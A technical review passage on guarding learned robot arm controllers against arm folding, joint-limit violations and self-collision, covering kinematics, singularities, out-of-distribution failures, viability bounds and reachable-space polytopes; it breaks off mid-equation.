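# Reachability analysis and kinematic constraints as safeguards for learned robot arm controllers

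## Robot arms, configuration space and learned controllers

A robot arm is a chain of rigid links connected by motorized joints, with a base at one end and a hand, usually a gripper, at the other. Engineers used to program its motion in advance, for factory lines where little changed. Increasingly, a neural network chooses the motion instead, and it can move the arm into a posture absent from its training data. One safeguard, reachability analysis, computes where the arm could go from its current state. Kinematic constraints rule out some of those places in advance, often using a polytope, a convex region with flat faces that a computer can check quickly.

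One posture to rule out is a folded arm, which bends back on itself until it nears a joint limit, a singularity (a configuration in which the hand cannot move in some direction, whatever the joint speeds) or contact with its own links or base. "Arm folding" is a description, not an established term in robotics.

### From joint angles to the hand and back

A revolute joint turns like an elbow, and a prismatic joint slides like a drawer. The textbook *Robot Modeling and Control* describes an arm's configuration by a list q with one number per joint, an angle for a revolute joint or a length for a prismatic one. The number of joints gives the arm's degrees of freedom, and the set of all possible lists is the arm's configuration space. A six-joint arm has a six-dimensional configuration space, in which a posture is a point and a movement is a curve.

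Forward kinematics is the calculation that goes from q to the position and orientation of the hand, together called its pose. For an arm with two links of length 1 moving in a plane, Tedrake (2020), in *Robotic Manipulation*, gives the hand's position in the form

x = cos q₁ + cos(q₁ + q₂), y = sin q₁ + sin(q₁ + q₂),

where q₁ is the shoulder angle and q₂ the bend of the elbow, with zero meaning straight. Every configuration yields exactly one hand position.

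Inverse kinematics runs the other way, from a desired hand pose to joint angles, and it is messier. For links of length L₁ and L₂ and a target at distance d from the shoulder, *Chapter 6. Inverse Kinematics*, part of an online robotics text, derives the condition

cos q₂ = (d² − L₁² − L₂²) / (2L₁L₂).

If the right-hand side exceeds 1, the target is out of reach. Otherwise there are normally two solutions, one with the elbow up and one with it down. With one-meter links and a target one meter away, the elbow bends 120 degrees in either direction. For a target 20 centimeters from the shoulder, the formula gives about 168.5 degrees, which lays the forearm almost flat against the upper arm. The formula treats the links as lines without thickness, so it doesn't account for the possibility that a real arm might hit itself on the way.

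It also does not account for joint limits, the ends of each joint's travel. If the elbow can bend at most 150 degrees, this arm cannot bring its hand closer than about 52 centimeters to its shoulder. These limits are easy to write down because each applies to a single joint, and together they form a box in configuration space. Self-collision is harder to describe because whether the hand strikes the base depends on the shoulder, elbow and wrist together. The forbidden region therefore has a curved, irregular boundary, and an arm can collide with itself even when every joint is within its limits.

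### The Jacobian and singularities

The Jacobian J(q) is the matrix that converts joint speeds into the velocity of the hand:

hand velocity = J(q) × joint velocity.

The Jacobian J changes with the arm's configuration. For the two-link arm with unit links, the determinant of J is sin q₂, which is zero when the elbow is straight or bent through 180 degrees. The arm is therefore singular at full stretch and at full fold. At full stretch, the hand can swing sideways but cannot, at that instant, move toward or away from the shoulder.

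Tedrake shows that the two-link arm can still pass through full stretch and out again at constant joint speeds. Problems arise when a controller inverts J to find the joint velocities for a particular hand velocity. With one-meter links and the elbow 10 degrees from straight, drawing the hand inward at 10 centimeters per second requires an elbow speed of about 66 degrees per second. At 1 degree from straight, it requires about 657. An arm that cannot turn that fast will typically limit each joint's speed separately. The joints then no longer move in proportion, and the hand can, in Tedrake's words, "run wildly off course."

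### Why a safe hand does not make a safe arm

Monitoring only the hand is not enough to safeguard a robot arm, because the rest of the arm may be able to move while the hand stays still. Six numbers specify the pose of a hand in space. According to *Chapter 6. Inverse Kinematics*, an arm with six joints generally has a finite number of configurations for each pose it can reach, and an arm with seven has infinitely many. *Redundancy parameterization and inverse kinematics of 7-DOF revolute manipulators* (Elias and Wen, 2023) describes how a seven-joint arm moves among these configurations by swinging its elbow around the line from shoulder to wrist. A person can do the same by pressing a palm to a table and raising the elbow. As the robot's elbow swings, it may hit the robot's own base, or a joint may reach its limit, without any change in the hand's pose.

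The spare freedom also lets the posture drift. A common solver picks the smallest joint speeds that produce the required hand velocity. Tedrake, and separately Elias and Wen, point out that with this solver the hand can trace a closed loop and return to its starting pose while the elbow ends up somewhere else. A robot repeating one pick-and-place cycle could therefore make the same hand motion every time while its elbow drifts toward a limit. Keeping joint speeds small at each instant also does not keep the arm away from singularities.

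### Learned controllers and what they output

A policy is the learned controller, which maps observations, such as camera images and joint readings, to actions. Imitation learning fits the policy to demonstrations, typically recorded while a person steers the robot. In the simplest version, the network learns to minimize the squared difference between its action and the demonstrator's. If demonstrators sometimes passed an obstacle on the left and sometimes on the right, the network tends to average the two routes. Diffusion policies, and the closely related flow-matching policies, turn random noise into an action step by step, so they can represent both routes. However, successive samples may follow different routes, and Agia (2026) warns in *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* that such conflicts can end in a collision.

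Vision-language-action (VLA) models are built on a large network pretrained on images and text. They map camera images and a written instruction to actions. Agia considers them among the most capable manipulation policies but still well below human reliability. Reinforcement learning can work without demonstrations. It improves a policy by trial and error to increase a numerical reward, usually in simulation first.

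These labels describe how a policy is trained. For a safeguard, the format of the policy's output matters more, and it varies within each family. Some policies output joint targets, while others output hand poses, which an inverse-kinematics solver must convert before the arm can move. The imitation policy that Alvarez, Watanabe and colleagues ran on a shop-shelf robot in *When Absolute State Fails* (2026) outputs joint targets. The diffusion policies in Agia's work may output hand poses or velocities. In *EigenDEXplore* (2026), which concerns robot hands with many finger joints, the reinforcement-learning policies output joint targets or increments to them, and the software clips the incremental targets to the joint limits. This clipping is a crude kinematic constraint, but it does not prevent fingers from hitting each other.

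In *Demystifying Action Space Design for Robotic Manipulation Policies*, Feng, Zheng and colleagues (2026) compared the formats directly in more than 13,000 runs on real robots. They note that researchers used to prefer hand poses and that recent models such as the VLA π0.5 have moved toward joint targets, partly to avoid numerical problems in inverse kinematics. In their tests, joint-space increments with a flow-matching policy did best, averaging 88.0 out of 100 across platforms, against 82.9 for hand-pose increments and 79.6 for absolute joint targets. Hand poses did better when one policy had to serve different robots or when the team fine-tuned a pretrained VLA model. Both formats will therefore stay in use, and a safeguard has to handle both.

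When the policy outputs joint targets, software can immediately compare them with the joint limits and run forward kinematics to look for self-collision. Checking a hand pose alone can't establish where the elbow will be, so for policies that output hand poses, software has to apply the constraint inside the inverse-kinematics solver or after it.

Most current imitation policies also output an action chunk, a short sequence of future actions. Feng and colleagues trained theirs to predict 60 actions, or two seconds of motion. In the main comparison, they executed 30 or 60 of those actions before predicting again, so the arm followed a plan based on a single observation for one to two seconds.

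### Out of distribution, in three senses

Out of distribution (OOD) means unlike the policy's training data. With a robot arm, the observation, the robot's state or the command can be OOD. The observation is OOD if, for example, somebody has moved the camera. The state is OOD if the robot's joint angles or speeds lie outside those in the demonstrations, even when the camera image looks ordinary. The command is OOD if the policy outputs a target or a jump unlike any the demonstrators gave.

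A 5-degree elbow increment may be the most common command in the dataset, but it still exceeds a joint limit when the elbow is 3 degrees from that limit. A detector for unusual commands would not flag it, so the detector cannot replace a check on the geometry.

Benchmarks have started to test different kinds of disturbance separately. *LIBERO-MOR* (2026) disturbs seven VLA models in vision, language, proprioception (the robot's readings of its own joints), action execution and environment, and finds large gaps in robustness despite high scores on undisturbed tasks. *LIBERO-Plus* (2025) reports success falling from 95% to below 30% under modest changes, with camera viewpoint and the robot's initial state among the most damaging. Changing the written instruction barely altered what the models did, so telling a policy to keep its elbow out is unlikely to help. *IndustrialVLA-Bench* (2026) ran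 six models on the *LIBERO-Plus* disturbances and found average success of 58.26% under camera changes and 60.35% under robot changes. However, it labels the robot changes "robot appearance or embodiment," while *LIBERO-Plus* refers to initial states, so the 60.35% is weak evidence about unfamiliar joint angles. All these figures measure task failure, which is not necessarily dangerous.

Alvarez and colleagues provide closer evidence of the danger. Their robot carries a seven-joint arm on two linear rails, and they trained policies on about 70 hours of demonstrations of a bottle-handling task. The policy that received and output absolute rail positions succeeded in 5% of trials from familiar starting positions. From unfamiliar ones, it moved so dangerously that the team halted the test and recorded a score of zero. Measuring rail positions relative to the start of each episode raised success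 to 50% from familiar positions and 25% from unfamiliar ones. The test involved a real state shift and unsafe movements, but the shift was in the rails rather than in rotating joints, and the absolute policy performed poorly even from familiar positions. The team leaves non-linear joints to later work.

### Compounding error

A policy that starts in a familiar state can still drift into unfamiliar ones. A small error puts the arm slightly off the demonstrated path. The policy then chooses its next action from a slightly unfamiliar state, so that action is a little worse and the arm drifts further. If each step enlarged the deviation by 5%, it would grow by a factor of about 131 in a hundred steps, which take two seconds at 50 commands per second.

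*The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (2025) proves that in some control problems, even with a stable system and a smooth expert, any algorithm that returns a smooth policy of a simple kind has an error that grows exponentially with the length of the task. This is a worst case over a family of problems, so the error need not grow this way for every arm. In the paper's experiments, diffusion policies drifted less than plain regression, and action chunking reduced the drift further. *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning* (2025) supplies theory for the benefit of chunking and adds a second remedy, which is to inject noise into the expert's actions during data collection so that the data include recoveries from small mistakes.

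Errors can also accumulate within a chunk if each action is an increment on the previous one. Feng and colleagues show that the worst-case error then grows in proportion to the chunk's length, by a factor of roughly 38 for 60 actions. If every action is instead an offset from the state at the start of the chunk, the factor is 1. Hardware adds further errors, and in the real-robot tests of *RobustVLA* (2025), motor calibration errors, communication jitter and actuator delays were enough to cause large downstream failures in the baseline models.

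### Where the safety filter sits

A safety filter is a layer between the policy and the robot that checks each action and changes it if needed. Typically, the policy first proposes an action. If the action is a hand pose, an inverse-kinematics solver converts it to a joint command. The filter then checks the joint command, and a low-level controller drives the motors toward it. Sensors report the new state to the policy and the filter.

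Hsu, Hu and Fisac (2023), in *The Safety Filter*, divide the filter into a monitor that checks the proposed action, an intervention scheme that alters or replaces it, and a fallback policy that can keep the robot safe. On an arm, the fallback often just stops the joints. *Safe Online Learning via Smooth Safety-Structured Policy Composition* (2026) observes that most existing filters either leave the action alone or override it.

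The monitor must account for future states as well as the current one. An elbow turning at 100 degrees per second, with brakes that slow it by 1,000 degrees per second each second, needs 5 degrees to stop. If it is moving at that speed toward its limit and is 2 degrees away, it has not yet violated the limit but can no longer avoid doing so. Hsu and colleagues therefore distinguish the constraint set, all states that are not yet failures, from a safe set, states from which some control policy can avoid failure forever. An ideal filter would use the largest safe set and override only actions that leave it. The policy could then pursue its task without regard to safety, and engineers could design the filter without knowing the task. Nobody can compute this ideal filter for most real robots. The standard grid method is limited to about six continuous state variables, and a seven-joint arm has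 fourteen, seven angles and seven speeds. Practical filters therefore use smaller safe sets and intervene more often than necessary.

Even this weaker separation is worth having. *Towards Trustworthy Physical Intelligence* (2026) recommends keeping learned policies separate from independently enforced constraints wherever practicable. It also proposes measuring a system's progress by the share of critical hazards with a barrier that does not rely on the learned policy. Such barriers include independently evaluated safety filters, mechanical limits and safety-rated stops. According to *Physical AI* (2026), a survey, a filter needs fresh state estimates with justified error bounds, corrections that the robot can carry out, and a fallback for when the filter's own optimization fails. The survey also describes action chunks that expire and need a new check before the robot may use them, since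 the arm may have moved since the policy planned them. The order of the layers also matters, because if the low-level controller clips joint speeds after the filter has approved a command, the arm carries out an unchecked motion.

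## How a learned policy comes to fold an arm

Take a planar arm with an upper arm 0.4 meters long and a forearm of 0.3 meters. Even when the elbow bends all the way, the hand stays 10 centimeters from the shoulder, because the forearm is that much shorter than the upper arm. Mishra and Chakrabarty (2025), in *Task-Aware Morphology Optimization of Planar Manipulators via Reinforcement Learning*, give the general rule: the hand of a two-link arm can reach distances from |L₁ − L₂| to L₁ + L₂, which here means 0.1 to 0.7 meters. They also use a standard measure of how freely the hand can move, called manipulability. For this arm it is

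w = L₁L₂ |sin q₂|,

where q₂ is again the bend of the elbow. Manipulability equals the size of the Jacobian's determinant, so it falls to zero at a singularity.

| Elbow bend | Distance from shoulder to hand | Manipulability |
|---|---|---|
| 10° | 0.697 m | 0.021 |
| 90° | 0.500 m | 0.120 |
| 150° | 0.205 m | 0.060 |
| 170° | 0.117 m | 0.021 |
| 180° | 0.100 m | 0 |

Manipulability is the same at an elbow angle of 10 degrees as at 170, so a safeguard that uses only manipulability cannot distinguish an arm that is reaching out from one that is folding up. It also needs the elbow angle or the distance to the hand.

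When the arm is almost fully folded or fully stretched, small movements of the hand require large movements of the elbow. Pulling the hand 1.7 centimeters toward the shoulder bends the elbow the last 10 degrees from 170 to a complete fold, while the same pull near 90 degrees bends it by only about 4 degrees. Because real links have thickness, the arm hits itself before it reaches the singularity at full fold. If both links are 6 centimeters thick, the tip of the forearm touches the upper arm at about 168 degrees.

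If a policy outputs a target hand position 5 centimeters from the shoulder, the inverse-kinematics formula gives cos q₂ = −1.03, which no angle satisfies. A strict solver reports that there is no solution, and the arm can stay where it is. A solver that rounds −1.03 to −1, or that finds the nearest position the hand can reach, returns 180 degrees. The arm then folds flat, with its hand still 5 centimeters from the target. If the elbow has a joint limit at 150 degrees, the hand gets no closer to the shoulder than 20.5 centimeters, and a controller that keeps correcting the remaining error presses the joint against its limit. A misplaced target can therefore fold the arm even if the policy never outputs an unusual joint angle.

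No published study appears to report this failure as "arm folding", and "folding" in robotics papers nearly always refers to laundry. The closest named failures are in *DexEngine* (2026), which converts human demonstrations into robot data. *DexEngine* defines a "jump" as a change of more than 1 radian in the list of arm joint angles between consecutive frames, or a swing of the elbow by more than 180 degrees within half a second. It defines an "arm flip" as a joint rotating more than 180 degrees within two seconds. Both are sudden, whereas an arm can fold slowly. Researchers have also measured self-collisions, stalls at joint limits and an arm stuck near a robot's torso, which are similar to folding. All these failures have several different causes.

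### Targets too close or out of reach

Deniz, Parsons and Auat Cheein (2026), in *Energy-Efficient Arm Reaching for a Humanoid Robot via Deep Reinforcement Learning*, found that many targets in an arm's intended work area can be out of reach. They used reinforcement learning to train a policy for the seven-joint left arm of a Unitree G1 humanoid, intended for apple picking. They sampled 80 random points in the work area and ran an inverse-kinematics solver on each from 30 random starting guesses. The hand could get within 2 centimeters of only 24 points. It typically missed the others by about 10 centimeters, and the worst by about 41.

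Targets less than 10 centimeters in front of the torso caused something closer to folding. The arm could get physically stuck in a configuration up to about 54 degrees from the commanded one, and where it stuck depended on its earlier movements. This problem never occurred in training, because the simulated joints carried out every command exactly. The team does not report how often the arm got stuck.

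In a second simulator with more realistic physics, the policy succeeded on 46% of 200 targets. The team then restricted the task to targets at least 10 centimeters in front of the torso and within 2 centimeters of a position the hand could reach. With this restriction, the policy succeeded on 19 out of 20. On the physical robot, all 30 trials under the same restriction ended within the tolerance of 4 centimeters and 8.6 degrees.

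The policy succeeded on about 71% of the same 200 targets in the simpler simulator, so most of them must have been within reach. That is hard to reconcile with Deniz and colleagues' claim that reachability is the dominant factor in the gap. Restricting the targets also removed the area near the torso and may have left easier targets in general, and the team did not test these effects separately. Still, the restriction was an easy fix that required no retraining.

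A long arm working close to its base may have a similar problem. In *ROBOGATE*, Kim (2026) ran a scripted pick-and-place controller on three simulated arms from one manufacturer, with the work area centered about half a meter from the base. The arm with a 0.5-meter reach succeeded in 9.6% of trials, the 0.85-meter arm in 74.3%, and the 1.3-meter arm in 61.6%. Kim suggests that the longest arm needed extreme joint configurations to work so near its base. However, every failure in these trials was a missed grasp, so the posture explanation is an untested guess.

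Sometimes the target is fine at first, but the task then forces the arm into a bad configuration. To open a cabinet door, the hand must follow the door's arc around its hinge, whatever that requires of the elbow and wrist. *ArticuBot* (2025), which trains a policy to open cabinets, drawers and appliances, shows a real robot hitting a joint limit partway through opening a cabinet. The paper gives this as a single example and doesn't report how often such failures occur.

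### Unfamiliar starting postures

An arm may start in a posture that the policy never trained on, so its state is out of distribution even if the targets are reachable and familiar. The clearest measurements come from *Learning Reach-Avoid Task with Reinforcement Learning* (Weihing and Eivazi, 2026). In their simulation, a policy that outputs joint commands has five seconds to bring the hand of a UR5e, a six-joint industrial arm, to a 1-centimeter target and keep it there. The episode ends if the arm hits itself. They trained each policy with five random seeds and tested every seed in 4,096 environments.

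| Training | Test | Targets reached | Self-collisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full workspace, narrow range of starting joints | Same | 98.9% | 1.0% |
| Full workspace, narrow range of starting joints | Full range of starting joints | 60.1% | 17.8% |
| Full workspace, full range of starting joints | Same | 95.9% | 2.5% |
| 30-centimeter cube in front of the robot | Same | 100% | 0% |
| 30-centimeter cube in front of the robot | Full workspace | 4.0% | 63.2% |

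The arm hit itself almost 18 times as often when a policy trained from a narrow range of starting joint positions was started from the full range. Another policy, trained on the full range, had few collisions there. It was therefore possible to escape the unfamiliar postures, but the first policy had not learned how.

The policy trained in the small cube did far worse. Under its control, the arm never hit itself inside the cube but did so in 63.2% of episodes in the full workspace, compared with 30% under random actions. Random movements may partly cancel out, whereas a policy that is wrong in a consistent direction keeps driving the arm until something stops it. The absence of self-collisions in a small workspace is therefore weak evidence that a policy will avoid them outside it.

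The hardware also affects how often an arm collides with itself. The UR5e's extra self-collisions were mainly between the wrist and the forearm, which cannot touch on the Franka arm because of its build. When Weihing and Eivazi trained a different algorithm on both arms, self-collisions occurred in 17.3% of episodes on the UR5e and 2.7% on the Franka.

In simulation, the obvious remedy is to start training episodes from the full range of postures. This lowered the success rate of the policy in the table by three percentage points compared with the easier, narrow-range task. In imitation learning, the remedy takes much more work, because somebody would have to put a real arm into many awkward postures and demonstrate the way out of each.

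### Actions at the wrong scale

Many policies output normalized numbers, for instance between −1 and 1. Separate software converts them into centimeters or radians using statistics from the training data. *Same Weights, Different Robot* (2026) studies deployments that combine the right network with the wrong statistics. The network's outputs stay the same, but the robot receives different physical commands. The paper calls this a silent interface failure and recommends checking for it before the robot moves, but does not claim that every mismatch is catastrophic.

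The two-link arm shows how such a mismatch could cause folding. Suppose the hand is 30 centimeters from the shoulder and the policy's action should move it 10 centimeters inward. At the correct scale, the elbow bends from 132 to 151 degrees. At twice the scale, the hand moves 20 centimeters, to the inner edge of its reach, and the elbow folds completely, to 180 degrees.

The best-known possible example of this failure in a test of real models comes from Kim, but the evidence is limited. Kim ran seven VLA models through 68 simulated industrial scenarios, and none of them completed any. Six models mostly missed the object, which no limit on posture would prevent. The seventh, SmolVLA, collided in 66 of the scenarios, but the arm hit the table and obstacles, not itself. Kim thinks SmolVLA probably overshot because of a mismatch in action scale. That is plausible, since the test software multiplied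 every model's position outputs by 0.02 meters and its rotation outputs by 0.05 radians, but Kim does not report running SmolVLA again at another scale.

A fault in the shared test software could also explain why all seven models scored zero. Kim rejects this explanation because a scripted controller completed all 68 scenarios. But a scripted controller presumably does not use camera images or need a model's outputs converted, so there could still be a fault in those parts of the system.

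A scale error doesn't always build up, because a policy that observes the arm after each step and commands the next movement from its measured position can correct an overshoot. A policy that executes an action chunk can't do so until the chunk ends. A detector for unusual camera images might also miss the fault. *LIBERO-RIG* (2026), a benchmark of hardware and setup changes, includes four disturbances that alter how the robot executes commands or reports its state without changing the image.

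### Jumps and stalls in inverse kinematics

When a policy outputs hand poses, the inverse-kinematics solver selects either the elbow-up or the elbow-down solution. For a target 20 centimeters from the shoulder, the two solutions bend the elbow 151 degrees in opposite directions. To switch between them, the elbow must pass through one of the arm's two singularities, either by turning 302 degrees through full stretch or 58 degrees through full fold. Software that treats angles as repeating every 360 degrees and takes the shorter route will send the elbow through full fold, which a real arm can't do without hitting itself.

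*MimicIK* (2026) describes sudden jumps in the joint commands from Pinocchio, a software library for robot kinematics and dynamics, near singularities. The solver was almost perfect by the usual measure, average hand error, which was 0.005 millimeters. But in one step, it commanded a joint movement of 243.6 radians, or nearly 39 full turns in a twentieth of a second. The paper attributes this to the solver flipping the wrist from one solution to another. A flip alone should need no more than about one turn, so most of the movement probably comes from inverting a nearly singular Jacobian without limiting the result. No arm could carry out this command, but an arm that limited the command to its maximum speed could still move violently.

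Learned solvers can also jump between solutions. *Exploring the Intrinsic Geometry of Diffusion Models with Constrained Inverse Kinematics* (2026) interpolated between pairs of solutions from a diffusion model for the six-joint UR5 while keeping the target pose fixed. The hand stayed close to the target, with an error of 1.61 millimeters and 0.35 degrees, but the arm switched abruptly between separate solutions, passing through as many as four on a single path.

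An arm can also hit itself on the way to a valid configuration, so checking only the destination is not enough. As a baseline, Weihing and Eivazi commanded the UR5e to move directly to a joint configuration known to reach the target, and it hit itself in 22.2% of episodes.

Other solvers fail by getting stuck. In *PolicyIK*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested three tuned classical controllers on 4,120 simulated tasks with a seven-joint arm. They generated every target from a valid configuration, so the arm could reach all of them. On 34 to 35% of the tasks, the controllers failed to bring the hand within 1 centimeter and 2 degrees of the target while a joint was close to its limit. These controllers make small local improvements, and at a joint limit there may be none left, even though a quite different posture would reach the target. The team's own controller, trained by reinforcement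 learning, solved about 90% of the same tasks to a much stricter tolerance.

The choice of solver can change how safe or capable a policy appears. Liu and colleagues used the VLA model π0.5 to control the arm in simulated pick-and-place tasks. With a default solver, it succeeded in 96.1% of trials with objects farther to the side, but only 85.5% with objects closest to the arm's mount, where grasping pushes a shoulder joint to its limit. Hand-tuning the same type of solver raised success on the closest objects to 96.8%, without any change to π0.5. Someone who tested only the default setup might have blamed the policy for the lower success rate near the mount, which was mostly due to the solver.

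### Small errors, drift and recovery

Small inaccuracies are enough to cause compounding error, even without a bad target, wrong scale or faulty solver. These inaccuracies remain even when the demonstrations are almost perfect.

In *How Well do Diffusion Policies Learn Kinematic Constraint Manifolds?*, Foland, Cohn and colleagues (2025) trained a diffusion policy to control two seven-joint arms carrying a box between them. To avoid dropping the box, the arms must keep their grippers in a fixed position and orientation relative to each other. During data collection, software held the grippers to this constraint within a tiny fraction of a millimeter. The team then measured how well the policy's predicted joint angles satisfied the constraint before any low-level controller could correct them.

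After training on 200 clean demonstrations in simulation, the policy still had an average error of 1.22 centimeters and 1.80 degrees. The position error with 50 demonstrations was 1.38 centimeters, so quadrupling the data reduced it by about an eighth. A policy trained on 100 real demonstrations had errors of 0.81 centimeters and 1.04 degrees and completed 73% of its trials. Soft grippers and a firm grasp compensated for some of the inaccuracy. Evidently, a policy can violate a constraint that all of its training demonstrations satisfied.

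This result does not automatically carry over to arm folding. A fixed relationship between two grippers is an equality constraint, so any deviation violates it. Joint limits and self-collision are inequality constraints, which an equally inaccurate policy can satisfy if the demonstrations stay well clear of the boundary. The concern is greatest when a task requires the arm to work near its limits, where a one-centimeter error could use up the whole margin.

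A policy may not recover once the arm has drifted. Jo, Kwon and colleagues (2026), in *Uncovering Vulnerability of Vision-Language-Action Models under Joint-Level Physical Faults*, locked one joint of a simulated arm for a number of steps, then released it and let the policy continue. The longer the lock had lasted, the less often the policy completed the task. A locked joint is an artificial source of drift, and the researchers measured task failure rather than whether the arm folded. But since the robot worked normally after the release, the failures must have come from the state the fault had left it in.

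A fault can lower a policy's success rate even when the arm can still reach every configuration it could before. The team showed this by greatly increasing the friction in one joint at a time. At the mildest of the three increases tested, the average success rate of π0.5 fell from 96.6% to 61.4%. The joints responded differently to the same commands, and the errors compounded.

When Jo and colleagues locked one joint throughout the task, π0.5 succeeded in 48.6% of trials on average. They also tried to compensate by specifying the locked joint to an inverse-kinematics solver, which used the other joints to bring the hand as close as possible to each commanded pose. Success fell slightly, to 46.8%. They argue that rearranging the other joints, together with small leftover errors, gradually took the arm away from the movements the policy had learned.

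## Joint limits, stopping distance and reachable-space polytopes

The simplest guard against folding is to clip each joint command to that joint's range. If the elbow may bend to 160 degrees and the policy commands 170, the software sends 160 instead. Clipping works for slow movements but ignores stopping distance. A joint moving at speed v that can brake at rate a needs

v² / (2a)

to stop. An elbow turning at 60 degrees per second, with brakes that slow it by 300 degrees per second each second, needs 6 degrees, so braking must begin at 154 degrees. Software that only compares the current angle with the limit would let the elbow carry on at 159. If braking began there, the elbow would need until 165 to stop. If there is a mechanical stop at 160, the elbow would hit it at about 55 degrees per second.

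Looking one step ahead doesn't solve the problem. *Robust Satisfaction of Joint Position and Velocity Bounds in Discrete-Time Acceleration Control* (Zanolli and Del Prete, 2023) describes a basic rule that limits a joint's acceleration so that its position and speed will be within bounds at the next time step. Suppose the controller sends 50 commands per second and the elbow is at 157.8 degrees, turning at 60 degrees per second. The rule permits full acceleration because the elbow will still be short of its 160-degree limit one step later. But even if the elbow just coasts to 159 degrees, the rule then requires it to brake at 1,000 degrees per second squared, more than three times what the brakes can deliver. Engineers often use a longer time step in the formula so that braking begins sooner, but Zanolli and Del Prete point out that this still doesn't guarantee that the position and acceleration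 limits remain compatible.

### Viable states

A joint's state, meaning its angle and speed, is viable if some sequence of accelerations within the motor's ability keeps the joint inside its limits forever. For an upper limit q_max, the condition is

v ≤ √(2a(q_max − q)),

which is the stopping-distance formula solved for speed. The elbow may turn at up to 110 degrees per second when it is at 140 degrees, 60 at 154 and only 24 at 159. A mirror-image condition covers the lower limit.

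*Joint Position and Velocity Bounds in Discrete-Time Acceleration/Torque Control of Robot Manipulators* (Del Prete, 2018) turned this condition into a range of permitted accelerations. At each time step, the software computes the highest and lowest acceleration that would leave the joint in a viable state at the next step. It also checks the movement between steps, because a joint can briefly cross a limit while moving from one viable state to another. The method adds no arbitrary margin, so the joint can use its full range, and the calculation is fast enough for high-frequency control.

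However, the method assumes that the joint accelerates exactly as commanded. Zanolli and Del Prete extended it to allow for an acceleration error of up to w, which could come from sensor noise, communication delays or an inaccurate model of the robot. In the worst case, the error reduces the deceleration by w, so a − w replaces a in the formula. If w is a third of a, the elbow needs 9 degrees to stop instead of 6, and must start braking at 151 degrees.

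They tested this on a simulated Baxter robot by commanding one joint to a target 0.5 radians beyond its limit and applying the worst permitted error throughout. Under the one-step rule, the joint exceeded both its position and speed limits. Del Prete's original method reduced the position violation but did not prevent it. The extended method prevented all violations, although the joint's acceleration oscillated more strongly near the limit.

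*VRA* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) shows that a varies with the speed of an electric motor. At high speed, a large braking current soon uses up the voltage available to the motor, so braking starts weak and strengthens as the joint slows. In the paper's hardware experiments, which included a quadruped with wheeled legs, standard viability bounds could cause vibration or task failure near the joint limits. The proposed method restricts commands to accelerations the motor can produce at its present voltage. The paper states that this does not guarantee safety, because a joint can obey every such command and still be moving too fast to stop in time. For a safeguard, the cautious choice is to compute the stopping distance from the weakest braking the motor delivers over the relevant speeds.

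### Building the limits into a policy's output

Limits on jerk, the rate at which acceleration changes, also lengthen the stop. Manufacturers set them because sudden changes in acceleration wear out the joints and make the arm vibrate. Suppose the elbow's acceleration can change by at most 2,000 degrees per second squared each second. Full braking then takes 0.15 seconds to build up and another 0.15 seconds to release, and the stopping distance from 60 degrees per second rises from 6 to 10.5 degrees. If the elbow is still speeding up at its maximum rate when the decision to stop comes, it needs almost 29 degrees. Determining whether the elbow can stop in time therefore requires its acceleration as well as its angle and speed.

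Kiemel and Kröger (2020), in *Learning Robot Trajectories subject to Kinematic Joint Constraints*, built limits on position, speed, acceleration and jerk into the output of a reinforcement-learning policy. For each joint, the network outputs a number m between −1 and 1. Software computes the lowest and highest safe acceleration, a_min and a_max, and converts m by the formula

acceleration = a_min + ½(1 + m)(a_max − a_min).

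Every output is therefore safe, even if the network has learned its task badly. To find a_max for the position limit, the software solves for the acceleration during the next step that would bring the joint to rest exactly at the limit if it then braked as hard as it could. It repeats this for the other limits and takes the smallest result.

The calculation accounts for how often the network makes a decision. An existing trajectory-generation library, which assumes continuous control, kept a joint within its limits at 300 decisions per second but let it exceed its position and speed limits at 10 per second. Policies that output action chunks may go a second or more between predictions, so a filter for them has to run at its own, faster rate or account for the wait when it finds a safe stop.

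Kiemel and Kröger compared their method with the usual alternative in reinforcement learning, lowering the reward when the policy breaks a limit. Hard penalties set the reward to zero at a violation, while soft penalties reduce it gradually once a joint passes half its maximum position or speed. The task was to move all seven joints of a simulated KUKA arm as fast as possible. They ran each trained network for 1,000 episodes.

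| Method | Decisions per second | Episodes with a violation | Average speed (limit = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe range | 240 | 0% | 0.91 |
| Soft penalties | 240 | 8.0% | 0.51 |
| Hard penalties | 240 | 52.7% | 0.71 |
| Safe range | 20 | 0% | 0.88 |
| Soft penalties | 20 | 1.2% | 0.44 |
| Hard penalties | 20 | 41.5% | 0.58 |

The policy with built-in limits was safer and faster. The task probably exaggerates the difference, since it rewards the arm for swinging between its limits, where penalties do the most harm. But even in an easier task, penalties would only discourage violations, not prevent them.

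Computing the safe range took 111 microseconds per joint, or less than a millisecond for the whole arm. The main practical drawback is that the same network output produces different accelerations in different states. The policies in the table learned with this conversion in place. Adding it to a policy trained without it would change the accelerations that the policy's outputs produce.

The guarantee also applies to the commanded trajectory, which the real arm follows imperfectly. *Torque Control with Joints Position and Velocity Limits Avoidance* (2023) warns that the controller's reaction to a disturbance can take the arm outside its limits even when the reference trajectory stays within them. Kiemel and Kröger found that their arm followed the commanded accelerations less accurately at higher decision rates. One solution is to leave a margin at each limit at least as large as the tracking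 error.

### From joint speeds to hand speeds

The Jacobian gives the simplest description of where the hand or the elbow could go in space, which limits on individual joints do not establish. If every joint has a minimum and a maximum speed, the permitted combinations of speeds form a box. The Jacobian stretches and skews this box into a velocity polytope, which contains every velocity the hand can have in the arm's current configuration.

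A common shortcut replaces the box of joint speeds with a ball, which gives an ellipsoid instead of a polytope but assumes that the joints cannot all move at full speed together. For the two-link arm with one-meter links, an elbow bent at 90 degrees and joints that can each turn at 1 radian per second, the polytope gives a top hand speed of 2.24 meters per second. An ellipsoid based on the largest ball that fits inside the box gives 1.62, which is 28% too low.

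That error is dangerous in a safeguard because the hand may travel farther than expected. Ellipsoids became popular because they are easy to compute, whereas finding the corners of a polytope used to be too slow while the robot was moving. Skuric, Padois and Daney (2020), in *On-line force capability evaluation based on efficient polytope vertex search*, reduced the time to less than 3 milliseconds for arms with six or seven joints. They mainly used this to compute the corresponding polytope of forces, and divided a 12-kilogram load between two arms according to what each could carry at that moment.

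A velocity polytope describes a single instant. Multiplying it by a tenth of a second gives a rough set of future hand positions, but wrongly assumes the hand can switch to any of these velocities immediately.

### The reachable-space polytope

Skuric, Padois and Daney (2022), in *Approximating robot reachable space using convex polytopes*, take account of the arm's current motion and the strength of its motors. Their starting point is the standard equation of motion for an arm,

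M q̈ = τ − τ_d,

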